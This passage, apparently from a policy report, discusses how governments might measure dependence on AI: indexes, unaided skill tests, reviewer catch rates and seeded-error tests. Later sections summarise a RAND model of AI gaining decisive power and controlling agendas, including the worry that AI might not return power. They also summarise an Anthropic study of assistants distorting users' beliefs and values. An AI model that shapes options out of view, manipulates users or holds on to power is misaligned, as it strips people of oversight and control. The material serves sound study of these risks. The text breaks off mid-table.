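권 (2026) reports these figures in *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제*, an analysis for the South Korean research institute POSRI, and uses the index much as its makers intended. South Korea ranked third in the number of notable AI models, with 5, compared with 50 for the United States and 30 for China. It ranked first in AI patents per person, and its adoption rate rose 4.8 percentage points, faster than any other country's. 권 contrasts these successes with shortages of talent, computing power and electricity that hinder the country's aim of becoming one of the top three AI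 powers.

In that kind of comparison, fast adoption counts as an achievement. For someone looking for dependence, it would be a reason to check whether South Korean firms and agencies could still work without AI. Adding adoption to a composite score would therefore require choosing whether to count it as an achievement or a warning.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), co-chairs Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault conclude that the field is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt". The report has plenty of data on how AI is scaling but less on how those surrounding systems are adapting, and its chapter on responsible AI explains why.

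### The chapter on responsible AI

The chapter divides responsible AI into dimensions such as safety, fairness and privacy. Stanford HAI writes that for several dimensions, including fairness, privacy and explainability, "the standardized data needed to track progress over time does ...". Almost all developers of leading models publish results on capability tests, but few publish results on responsible AI tests.

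Two of the dimensions are new in this edition and come close to the subject of control. One is "autonomy and human agency", meaning that people can make informed choices and act freely without AI unduly manipulating, coercing or replacing their decisions. The other is "human oversight and contestability", which covers meaningful human involvement and the ability to challenge, appeal or override a decision made with AI. Stanford HAI gives the example of an employer who uses AI to screen job applicants, has a person review every rejection, and gives applicants a clear way to ask for reconsideration.

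Human agency and human oversight are new dimensions, so earlier editions have no series under either name. The 2026 chapter has sections on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, but none on either of these two. Defining them is still progress, because statisticians need a definition before they can measure anything. The example could be turned into figures, such as how many rejected applicants asked for a person to review the decision and how many of those then got an interview.

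Some of the chapter's numbers describe what organisations have put in place. The share of businesses without any policy on responsible AI fell from 24 to 11 percent, and the number of jobs in AI governance grew by 17 percent in 2025. These are encouraging signs of effort, but a business can have a policy on human oversight and still give its reviewers only ten seconds per case. Other numbers rate the models. Models did far worse when the user was the one who held a false belief, and in one test the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 98.2 to 64.4 percent. The chapter also reprints counts from two incident databases.

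Stanford HAI also reports that improving a model on one dimension can make it worse on another. For example, improving privacy can reduce fairness, and improving safety can reduce accuracy. A composite score could stay flat while one dimension improved and another declined, so it helps that the chapter reports its statistics separately.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

One series in the chapter, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, does bear on what a state can find out. It rates, out of 100, how much the developers of major AI models disclose about them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and the effects of their models after release.

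Part of the fall may reflect changes in the index rather than greater secrecy among companies. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies had stayed at 58 and three newcomers had scored 20, the average would have dropped to 49 without any company disclosing less. Separating the two effects would require comparing the same companies on the same questions in both years.

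The index measures how much companies disclose about their models, so a score does not show whether anyone can control a model. But disclosure limits which other indicators a government can calculate. A government would need data on how people use a model after release to identify critical functions that depend on it, or to convert a count of incidents into a rate. A low score therefore suggests that the government will have to obtain such data another way.

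### Ratings of machines

The OECD has another set of measures with a similar name, the AI Capability Indicators. It released a beta version on 3 June 2025 after five years of work with more than 50 experts. They compare AI with people in nine areas:

- language
- vision
- creativity
- problem solving
- social interaction
- knowledge, learning and memory
- critical thinking and metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking
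- manipulation, meaning the handling of objects
- robotic intelligence

Each area has a five-level scale that runs up to full human equivalence, with the abilities hardest for AI to achieve at the top. The OECD briefly describes what systems at each level can do accurately and consistently. The experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta version but included in the technical report.

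These scales rate AI systems, so they would give the same result for every country, however much it depends on AI. If AI rose from level 3 to level 4 in language, one country's courts might dismiss their interpreters, while another's might keep them and use AI to check transcripts. Only the first country's courts would struggle if the AI failed. A country could also become more dependent even if AI did not improve, as its firms made more use of what it could already do.

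The indicators could still give a government early signs of where dependence on AI might develop, although they couldn't confirm that it had. The OECD has outlined a method for using them to study how AI changes the demand for skills. Where AI comes close to human level at a task, a statistical office could test how well people do it unaided, before employers stop training them.

### Why the indexes disagree

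Many other organisations publish AI indexes, and a government might hope to learn more by consulting several. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) covers an index of governments' readiness to use AI in public services, one on responsible AI, and one that ranks countries by investment, innovation and implementation.

The results often conflict. Correlations between the major AI readiness indexes average only 33 to 47 percent. A correlation measures whether the countries that do well in one index also do well in another: 100 percent means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. For a sense of scale, suppose one index ranks five countries in the order A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, C, D, A, E. The standard formula for comparing rankings, where *d* is the difference between a country's two ranks and *n* is the number of countries, gives

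*1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4*

or 40 percent. A country can thus be first in one index and fourth in another at the level of agreement that is typical of real ones.

Some of these differences are harmless, because an index of government readiness and an index of private investment measure different things. But many of the indexes are supposed to measure the same thing, "readiness", and define it differently. They also tend to use whatever data are easy to get, which can lag well behind actual adoption. Governments may also work towards the score itself. If an index rewards publishing a national strategy as much as training inspectors, a government can raise its rank faster by publishing a strategy.

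Averaging several of these indexes would therefore not produce a measure of dependence if none of them tests what happens when AI is withdrawn. Even if the indexes agreed, a country's overall rank would be of limited use, because dependence is specific to particular functions.

### A framework built around resilience

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, published in 2025, comes closer to what a government would need. It is based on the idea that the risk from an advanced AI system depends on the society around it as well as on the model, and it adapts existing methods for studying resilience. It groups its indicators under vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity.

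In a flood, for example, houses built beside a river make a town vulnerable, boats and trained rescuers help it cope, and the ability to rebuild on higher ground lets it adapt. For an AI outage in a hospital network, vulnerability might include the share of scans that only AI reads. Coping capacity might be the number of radiologists on call who can read scans unaided, and adaptive capacity might be the time it takes to train more of them or change supplier. These three concepts are close to the definition of dependence, which is also based on how much a service deteriorates and how quickly people can restore it.

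The framework is a structure for choosing indicators, so its value depends on which ones a government chooses. The easiest to find are general statistics, such as the number of doctors per person. That number stays the same whether or not the doctors can still read a scan without AI, so a government that relies on it could count on a coping capacity that no longer exists. National figures, like national ranks, also average over the few places where a failure would do the most damage.

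Treating the headings as independent also carries a risk. If the emergency services use AI to allocate ambulances, an AI outage that causes an emergency also weakens the response to it. A government would have to measure coping capacity with the AI switched off, or it could count the same system as both a source of risk and part of the protection.

The table compares the four sets on unaided skill, human influence over decisions, concentration in a few suppliers, and control over what AI systems do.

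| Set | Unaided skill | Human influence | Concentration | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Index | Covers jobs and skills; no direct measure of lost capability | Policy conditions only | No direct measure of workable alternatives | Policy conditions only |
| Stanford AI Index | No chapter on it | Defines human agency; no section on it | Counts notable models by country, not reliance on suppliers | Defines human oversight; reports model safety tests and incident counts |
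| OECD AI Capability Indicators | No; rates what AI can do | No | No | No |
| Societal Capacity Assessment Framework | Could fit under coping capacity | Could fit under vulnerability | Could fit under vulnerability | Could fit under coping capacity |

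## Tests of what people can still do without AI

An unaided test measures how well people do a job without AI, which none of these indexes does. People do a task that they normally do with AI, this time without it, and examiners score the results. A single test measures current skill, and repeated tests show whether it is changing. Researchers have tested doctors, programmers and students this way. Some studies found that unaided skill was lower after people had used AI, some found no change, and a few found an improvement.

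### How to run an unaided test

The first step is to choose a task that a critical function would need during an outage. A hospital, for example, would do better to test how doctors read emergency scans than how they write discharge letters. The task also has to be hard enough to show differences in skill. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment with 20 programmers, could not properly compare their accuracy with and without AI because scores bunched near the top, which is called a ceiling effect. On a test that easy, a skill could decline for years before the scores dropped.

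Examiners must keep people from using AI during these tests, which is difficult. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25 percent, so the researchers recruited people elsewhere and checked recordings of their screens. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a learning platform where students' results in unsupervised tests rose after ChatGPT's release while their results in supervised tests fell. A government that looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought the students were improving.

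The examiners then score everyone against the same standard every year. Grading people relative to one another would hide a shared decline, as normalising does in an index. Examiners can reuse some secret questions so that they don't mistake a harder paper for a loss of skill.

Finally, they repeat the test over several years on samples with a similar mix of experience, workplaces and case difficulty. Fan recommends testing people before they start using AI and again after a delay, and including problems unlike the ones they practised.

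The gap between people's scores with and without AI can grow without anyone losing skill. If officials score 60 unaided in both 2026 and 2031, but their score with AI rises from 75 to 90, the gap doubles only because the AI improved. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to a medical journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), sensibly recommends that hospitals audit performance with AI and without it as separate indicators.

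### Lost, never learned or no longer needed

A low score can mean that experienced staff have lost a skill, in which case practice may restore it. It can also mean that newcomers never learned the skill because AI did the work from their first day, in which case they will need training. If the skill is no longer worth keeping, the government can stop testing it.

The average score across all staff can fall because people lose skills or because new staff never learned them. Suppose an agency has 100 experienced caseworkers who score 80. Half of them retire, and their replacements score 50. The average falls to 65, although nobody has lost any skill. To distinguish the two causes, examiners would have to test the same people over time and compare new recruits with earlier recruits at the same stage.

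Whether a skill is worth keeping is a matter of judgement. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) think relying on language models is different from losing speed at mental arithmetic because of calculators. The argument that the loss of speed matters little is that calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models still make mistakes, and people use them for broad abilities, such as critical reasoning, that they also need for evaluating information in general. A state might keep testing a skill if people would need it in an outage, to check the AI's work or to learn some other important skill.

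### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most cited evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a good measure for testing doctors without AI because hospitals already record it and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

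Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), whose study has the same title as the letter, examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the days without it served as a test of what doctors could do unaided. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

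The fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

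The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent they found before it was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped at all, one explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors. The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

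Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised other objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite gives this some support, since doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking growths for them. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, and consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

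If a hospital suddenly lost its AI tools, doctors who were merely out of the habit of working without them would do as badly on the first day as doctors who had lost the skill, but they would recover sooner.

The Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and have called for randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

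### How many cases a test needs

A state that wanted to repeat the Polish comparison would first have to decide how many cases to collect. For two proportions, the usual formula is

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *n* is the number of cases in each period, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates before and after. The value of *z₁* is 1.96 for a test at the 5 percent level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The value of *z₂* is 0.84 for 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. For a fall from 28 to 22 percent,

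*n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036 ≈ 810*

The Polish study had 795 cases before and 648 after, which gives it a statistical power of about 75 percent. Budzyń and colleagues did not calculate power in advance, because they were using existing records.

Detecting smaller changes requires far more cases. A fall from 28 to 25 percent would take about 3,400 cases in each period to detect. A single hospital could hardly collect that many in a few months, but a national registry could.

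The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but one doctor's cases tend to be similar. If examiners draw a new sample of doctors each time, they should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per doctor and *ρ* measures how similar those cases are. With 20 cases per doctor and *ρ* = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the test needs about 1,600 cases from 80 doctors instead of 810 cases.

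Tests that give a score instead of a yes or no can use fewer people. The number needed in each group is *n* = 2(*z₁* + *z₂*)² / *d²*, where *d* is the expected difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). A large difference of 0.85 requires about 22 people in each group, but a difference of 0.2 requires about 390 and 0.1 almost 1,600. Fan advises planning for differences of 0.1 to 0.2 in studies of ordinary AI use, because real-life effects are likely to be weaker than those in experiments.

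### What happened in Norway after the AI was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, 31.5 percent with it and 30.0 percent after its removal. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

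This trial, with 5,013 examinations, was much larger than the Polish study, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the six experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase. The seven had also gained about a year and a half of experience since the first phase, which could have made up for any skill they lost by using the AI.

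The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. A government could check this by testing people on the first day without AI and again a few weeks later. The first test would show how badly a sudden outage would disrupt the service, and the second would show how well people would cope with a long one.

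Other findings from colonoscopy are more encouraging. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (discussed by Pedersen and colleagues) found that unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, and that the doctors who were already good at it kept improving. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in later examinations than doctors trained conventionally, but it compared only six people.

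### People who learn with AI

There is more experimental evidence on newcomers, because assigning students to use AI is easier than taking it away from a hospital. Bastani and colleagues published one of the largest experiments in 2025, conducted at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *unrestricted generative ai harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The third used a version that drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

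Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the textbook group on practice problems, but 17 percent worse on the exam, which they took without AI. Students who got hints did 127 percent better in practice, and the researchers detected no harm to their exam results. The same model could therefore damage learning or leave it intact, depending on how the school set it up. The experiment covered only one school and four sessions, so it can't show whether students would later catch up or fall further behind.

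Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among adults. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 17 percent lower, and on average they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

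The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check AI's work. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, so they probably learned more about finding them. Since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the lower scores reflect skills people never acquired rather than skills they lost. The assistant was a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents now do much more of the work themselves, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that they too improve productivity but harm understanding.

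Fan collects several other trials, and their results vary widely:

| Participants | How they used AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 117 students | Help with writing essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot for studying | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 211 students | Assistant they could use as they liked | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
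| 968 adults | AI coached them as they practised empathic communication | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |
| 1,222 adults | Help with the task itself | About 0.42 standard deviations lower |

The difference may depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves. Among the 211 students, the gains were concentrated in those who asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas or code averaged at least 65 percent. However, people chose how to use the AI, and stronger or more motivated learners may be more likely to ask for explanations.

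Few studies have followed learners for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among users on the rosters of two major contests that forbid AI. The study's explanation is that the contests' qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI instead of practising, leaving those who use it to support their practice.

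If a state tests only people who have already passed an AI-free exam, scores may hold steady while fewer people pass the exam. To detect that decline, the state would also have to record how many people took the exam and how many failed.

### The enrichment paradox

Some researchers fear that skill will not decline steadily as AI improves, but collapse at a certain point. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, present a mathematical model of how this could happen. Human capability, *H*, and the share of work people delegate to AI, *D*, both range from 0 to 1. *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale, where 1 is expert level. The model has two equations:

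*dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD*

*dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)*

In the first equation, people learn by doing the work they don't delegate, at a rate set by *α*, and forget what they delegate, at a rate set by *β*. The constant *ε*, which is 0.01, allows people to relearn a skill from almost nothing. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*γ*) and when others around them delegate (*δ*). Delegation reduces practice, which lowers human skill and makes the AI look even better by comparison.

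Recovery is slow because people build new skill on the skill they have. With no delegation, the learning term is 0.255*α* when skill (*H*) is 0.5 but only about 0.02*α* when it is 0.01, so people relearn roughly 13 times more slowly at the lower level.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability (*K*). Human capability settled above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. The threshold, where human capability falls most steeply, was about 0.85, but it moved between 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers changed their assumptions. In the equations alone, skilled people stay independent until *K* reaches 1. The lower threshold appears only in the simulation, where random events make some people dependent earlier.

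The model also implies that very reliable AI makes people more vulnerable, because they get less of the practice that failures force on them. At *K* = 0.9, human capability settled at 0.13 when the AI never failed and at 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Planned practice had a similar effect. When people had to do a fifth of their tasks unaided, capability rose from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues report this as a 92 percent increase over the baseline, but it is still less than a third of full capability. Two days in five without AI raised it to 0.53.

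Reliable AI also has the benefit that people need their old skills less often. Suppose an office's AI fails on ten days a year and the staff can do 80 percent of the work without it. The office loses two days' work a year. If a better AI fails on only one day, but the staff can do only 10 percent of the work without it, the office loses 0.9 days' work. It loses less work over the year but almost stops on the day the AI fails, which might be acceptable for a tax office but not for an ambulance service.

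The threshold remains untested, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They say current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not a threshold. They estimated those rates from single results, including the Turkish and Polish ones, so the doubts about those studies also apply to the rates. They also fitted the model to two decades of mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. The model fit well, but other changes in schools over that period could have produced the same pattern.

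They measured *K* by dividing AI's scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts. On that scale, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in 2023, and later systems scored between 0.94 and 0.96. If the threshold is real, AI has passed it, at least in the fields these benchmarks cover. The model describes where skill eventually settles, so the absence of a collapse so far doesn't refute it. The Norwegian doctors' steady results don't settle the question either, because the model also predicts that people recover if they lose only a little skill. A proper test would follow people using AI of different strengths for several years, then measure how well their skills recover without it.

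### Lessons from aviation

Airline pilots already take regular unaided tests. They must show in a simulator that they can handle failures, including failures of the automation, and those who don't pass must retrain. In the simulator, examiners can give every pilot the same emergency without endangering anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also recommended that airlines let pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight, as Park and colleagues note.

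Research on pilots suggests that such tests should cover judgement as well as manual skill. Park and colleagues report that pilots fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight, and that 38 to 44 percent failed basic tasks requiring awareness of their situation in simulator studies. They also report that pilots kept their motor skills much better. The Polish researchers, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, cite a study that found pilots' manual skills had weakened too.

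Most professions have no equivalent of a flight simulator, but examiners could often use recorded cases. Radiologists could read old scans whose correct diagnosis is known, and caseworkers could decide old claims. This would also avoid the ethical problem of testing on real patients, who might get a worse diagnosis while the AI is off.

A fallback drill tests whether a whole organisation could keep going without AI, which a test of individuals does not show. Managers cut off staff's access to the AI, then record how far output falls and how long staff take to restore the minimum acceptable service. The AI can keep running where staff can't see it, so that a supervisor can step in if someone is in danger. A drill can also reveal problems unrelated to skill, such as records that only the AI can search.

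A drill will make a service look more robust than it is if managers announce it a month ahead and call in extra staff for the day. A two-hour drill also can't show whether people could keep up the manual work for a week. To get comparable results, a state would need to set the length, notice and staffing in advance and keep them the same each time.

### Supporting indicators

Tests and drills are expensive, so a government would probably hold them only every year or two and watch cheaper indicators in between. The cheapest option is to ask people whether they feel less skilled. In a survey of US health workers that Scientific American reported, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Such worries are a reason to test these workers, but people don't judge AI's effects on themselves very well. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*,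 programmers rated their tasks as about equally difficult with and without AI, but with AI they reacted 11 percent more slowly to a separate signal, a measure of mental load.

A fall in junior hiring or training places is an early sign that newcomers may never acquire certain skills. Trainees often learn by doing simple work, which is also the easiest work to give to AI. Fan cites two studies that found less junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes how generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, a programme in which experienced programmers mentor newcomers to open-source software. A statistical office could divide the number of trainees by the number of skilled staff due to retire in the next ten years. If 300 air traffic controllers will retire and 150 trainees are likely to qualify, half the posts will have no trained successor. Since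 hiring also falls for other reasons, the office should compare occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't. It should also check how much of the work trainees do themselves, because they will not learn much if AI does all their exercises.

The number of certified staff shows how many people could take over at once, if it includes only those who have recently passed a test without AI. The number on duty matters more than the number employed. The ambulance control room described earlier must handle at least 80 calls an hour. If one dispatcher can handle five calls an hour without AI, the room needs 16 certified dispatchers on every shift. It might employ 40 certified dispatchers but have only 12 on duty at night, who could handle 60 calls an hour.

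## Measures of how much human decisions still count

Staff who could do their work without AI may still have little influence over decisions if they approve whatever the AI proposes. A rule that a person must sign every decision doesn't prevent this. A benefits officer who signs 400 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and her signature doesn't show whether she read them. Her judgement counts only if some of the decisions would have been different without her.

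In a 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI has authority over. He thinks trends matter most. An agency could log all three cheaply, but the override rate is easy to misread.

### Override rate and catch rate

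The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that a human reviewer changes or rejects. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong, and reviewers change 100 of its outputs. The override rate is 1 percent, but it could describe either of these offices:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 100 | 10 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers changed | 0 | 90 |
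| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 100 | 280 |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct. In Office A, review halves the number of wrong decisions. In Office B, reviewers miss 190 errors and add 90 of their own, so more decisions are wrong after review than before it.

Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 percent in Office A, the AI may have halved its errors while reviewers still catch half of them. Or the AI may make as many errors as before, and reviewers now catch only a quarter.

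An extremely low override rate can show that reviewers are missing errors. If an AI system is known to err in 2 percent of cases and a reviewer has approved 1,000 in a row, she has probably missed about 20 errors. But an agency can draw that conclusion only if it knows the AI's error rate, which it can't get from review records because a missed error looks the same in them as a correct output. To estimate the rate, the agency could have experts re-examine a random sample of cases, though at an error rate of 2 percent they would have to check 5,000 cases to find about 100 errors.

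### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test avoids most of that work. Testers place known errors among the AI's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.

Airports already test security staff this way. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial; otherwise it records a miss. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would otherwise have almost no data on whether its screeners could spot one.

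A benefits agency could take cases whose correct outcome it knows, insert mistakes of the kind its AI makes, and mix the cases into the reviewers' normal queue. It would have to remove these cases before sending any letters. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 inserted mistakes, the catch rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. Suppose reviewers corrected 90 real errors during the test. If they caught real errors at the same 60 percent rate, the AI made about 90 / 0.6 = 150 of them, and about 60 reached the public.

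That estimate depends on seeded errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. Obvious seeded errors, such as a pension for a four-year-old, lead to an overestimate of the share of real errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 90 percent of seeded errors but only 30 percent of real ones, the same 90 corrections would suggest a total of 100 real errors when there were 300. The best templates for seeded errors are probably past AI mistakes that came to light on appeal.

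Reviewers may also realise they are being tested and concentrate harder than usual, or learn to recognise the planted errors. People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so an agency whose AI errs once in 1,000 cases would overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch if it planted one in every 50. Planting fewer errors over a longer period is more realistic but delays the result.

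A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error, so testers also need to record how many correct outputs reviewers change. They should track what happens after a reviewer flags a case, since the commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also warns of institutions that respond slowly to problems their staff have correctly identified.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

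Catch rates show whether reviewers influence individual cases, but people can also lose influence because the group that makes the decisions changes. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions.

In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members, when they agree, can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

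Suppose a five-member committee allocates hospital funds, and the government gradually replaces its members with AI systems that have full votes. There are always ten minimal coalitions of three, but their composition changes:

| Seats | Only humans | Mixed | Only AI | Average human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans, 0 AI | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 humans, 2 AI | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
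| 2 humans, 3 AI | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% |

The average human share always equals the human share of seats, so here it adds nothing to a count of members. The number of all-human coalitions is more useful. When three humans are left, they can still outvote the two AI systems, but only if all three agree. If the AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need to win over just one human. After the next replacement, only the AI systems can decide anything on their own.

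Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. People can also lose influence through disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part. If the government cut the committee from five humans to three and left the rest of the work to software, every coalition would still be entirely human, but two people could decide instead of three.

The third route is agenda control, in which AI shapes which options people see. Suppose an AI system reduces ten possible sites for a hospital to two, and five humans vote on those. Humans cast every vote, but no coalition of them can choose any of the other eight sites. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the three routes, since people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. An agency could check for it by having experts draw up their own shortlist in a random sample of cases, and by recording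 how often officials choose something the AI didn't suggest.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That condition alone doesn't show that AI is in charge, because a company whose human founder decides everything also meets it. A government would have to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain power once AI holds it: the AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The mathematics of voting cannot prove these claims, because they are about institutions.

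A government could start with written rules, recording for each important type of decision who must approve it, who can veto it, who draws up the options, and which actions an AI system may take alone. It could repeat this every year and compare the results. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess what each new AI model might do to human decision-making.

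Coalition counts assume that a decision has identifiable participants and a known rule for combining their choices. A parliament or a parole board fits this well, but a housing market fits less well because prices result from thousands of separate choices rather than a vote. Counting humans also treats each one as an independent participant. If all five committee members follow the same AI system's advice without reading the papers, the table would still put the human share at 100 percent. Planting errors in the advice would help show whether the members were using their own judgement.

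### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

People also use AI for decisions about their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that this was reducing users' control. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, covered 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025.

Under one definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misrepresents her position.

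Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as users expressing regret or acting on false beliefs.

| Distortion of | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened, share of conversations |
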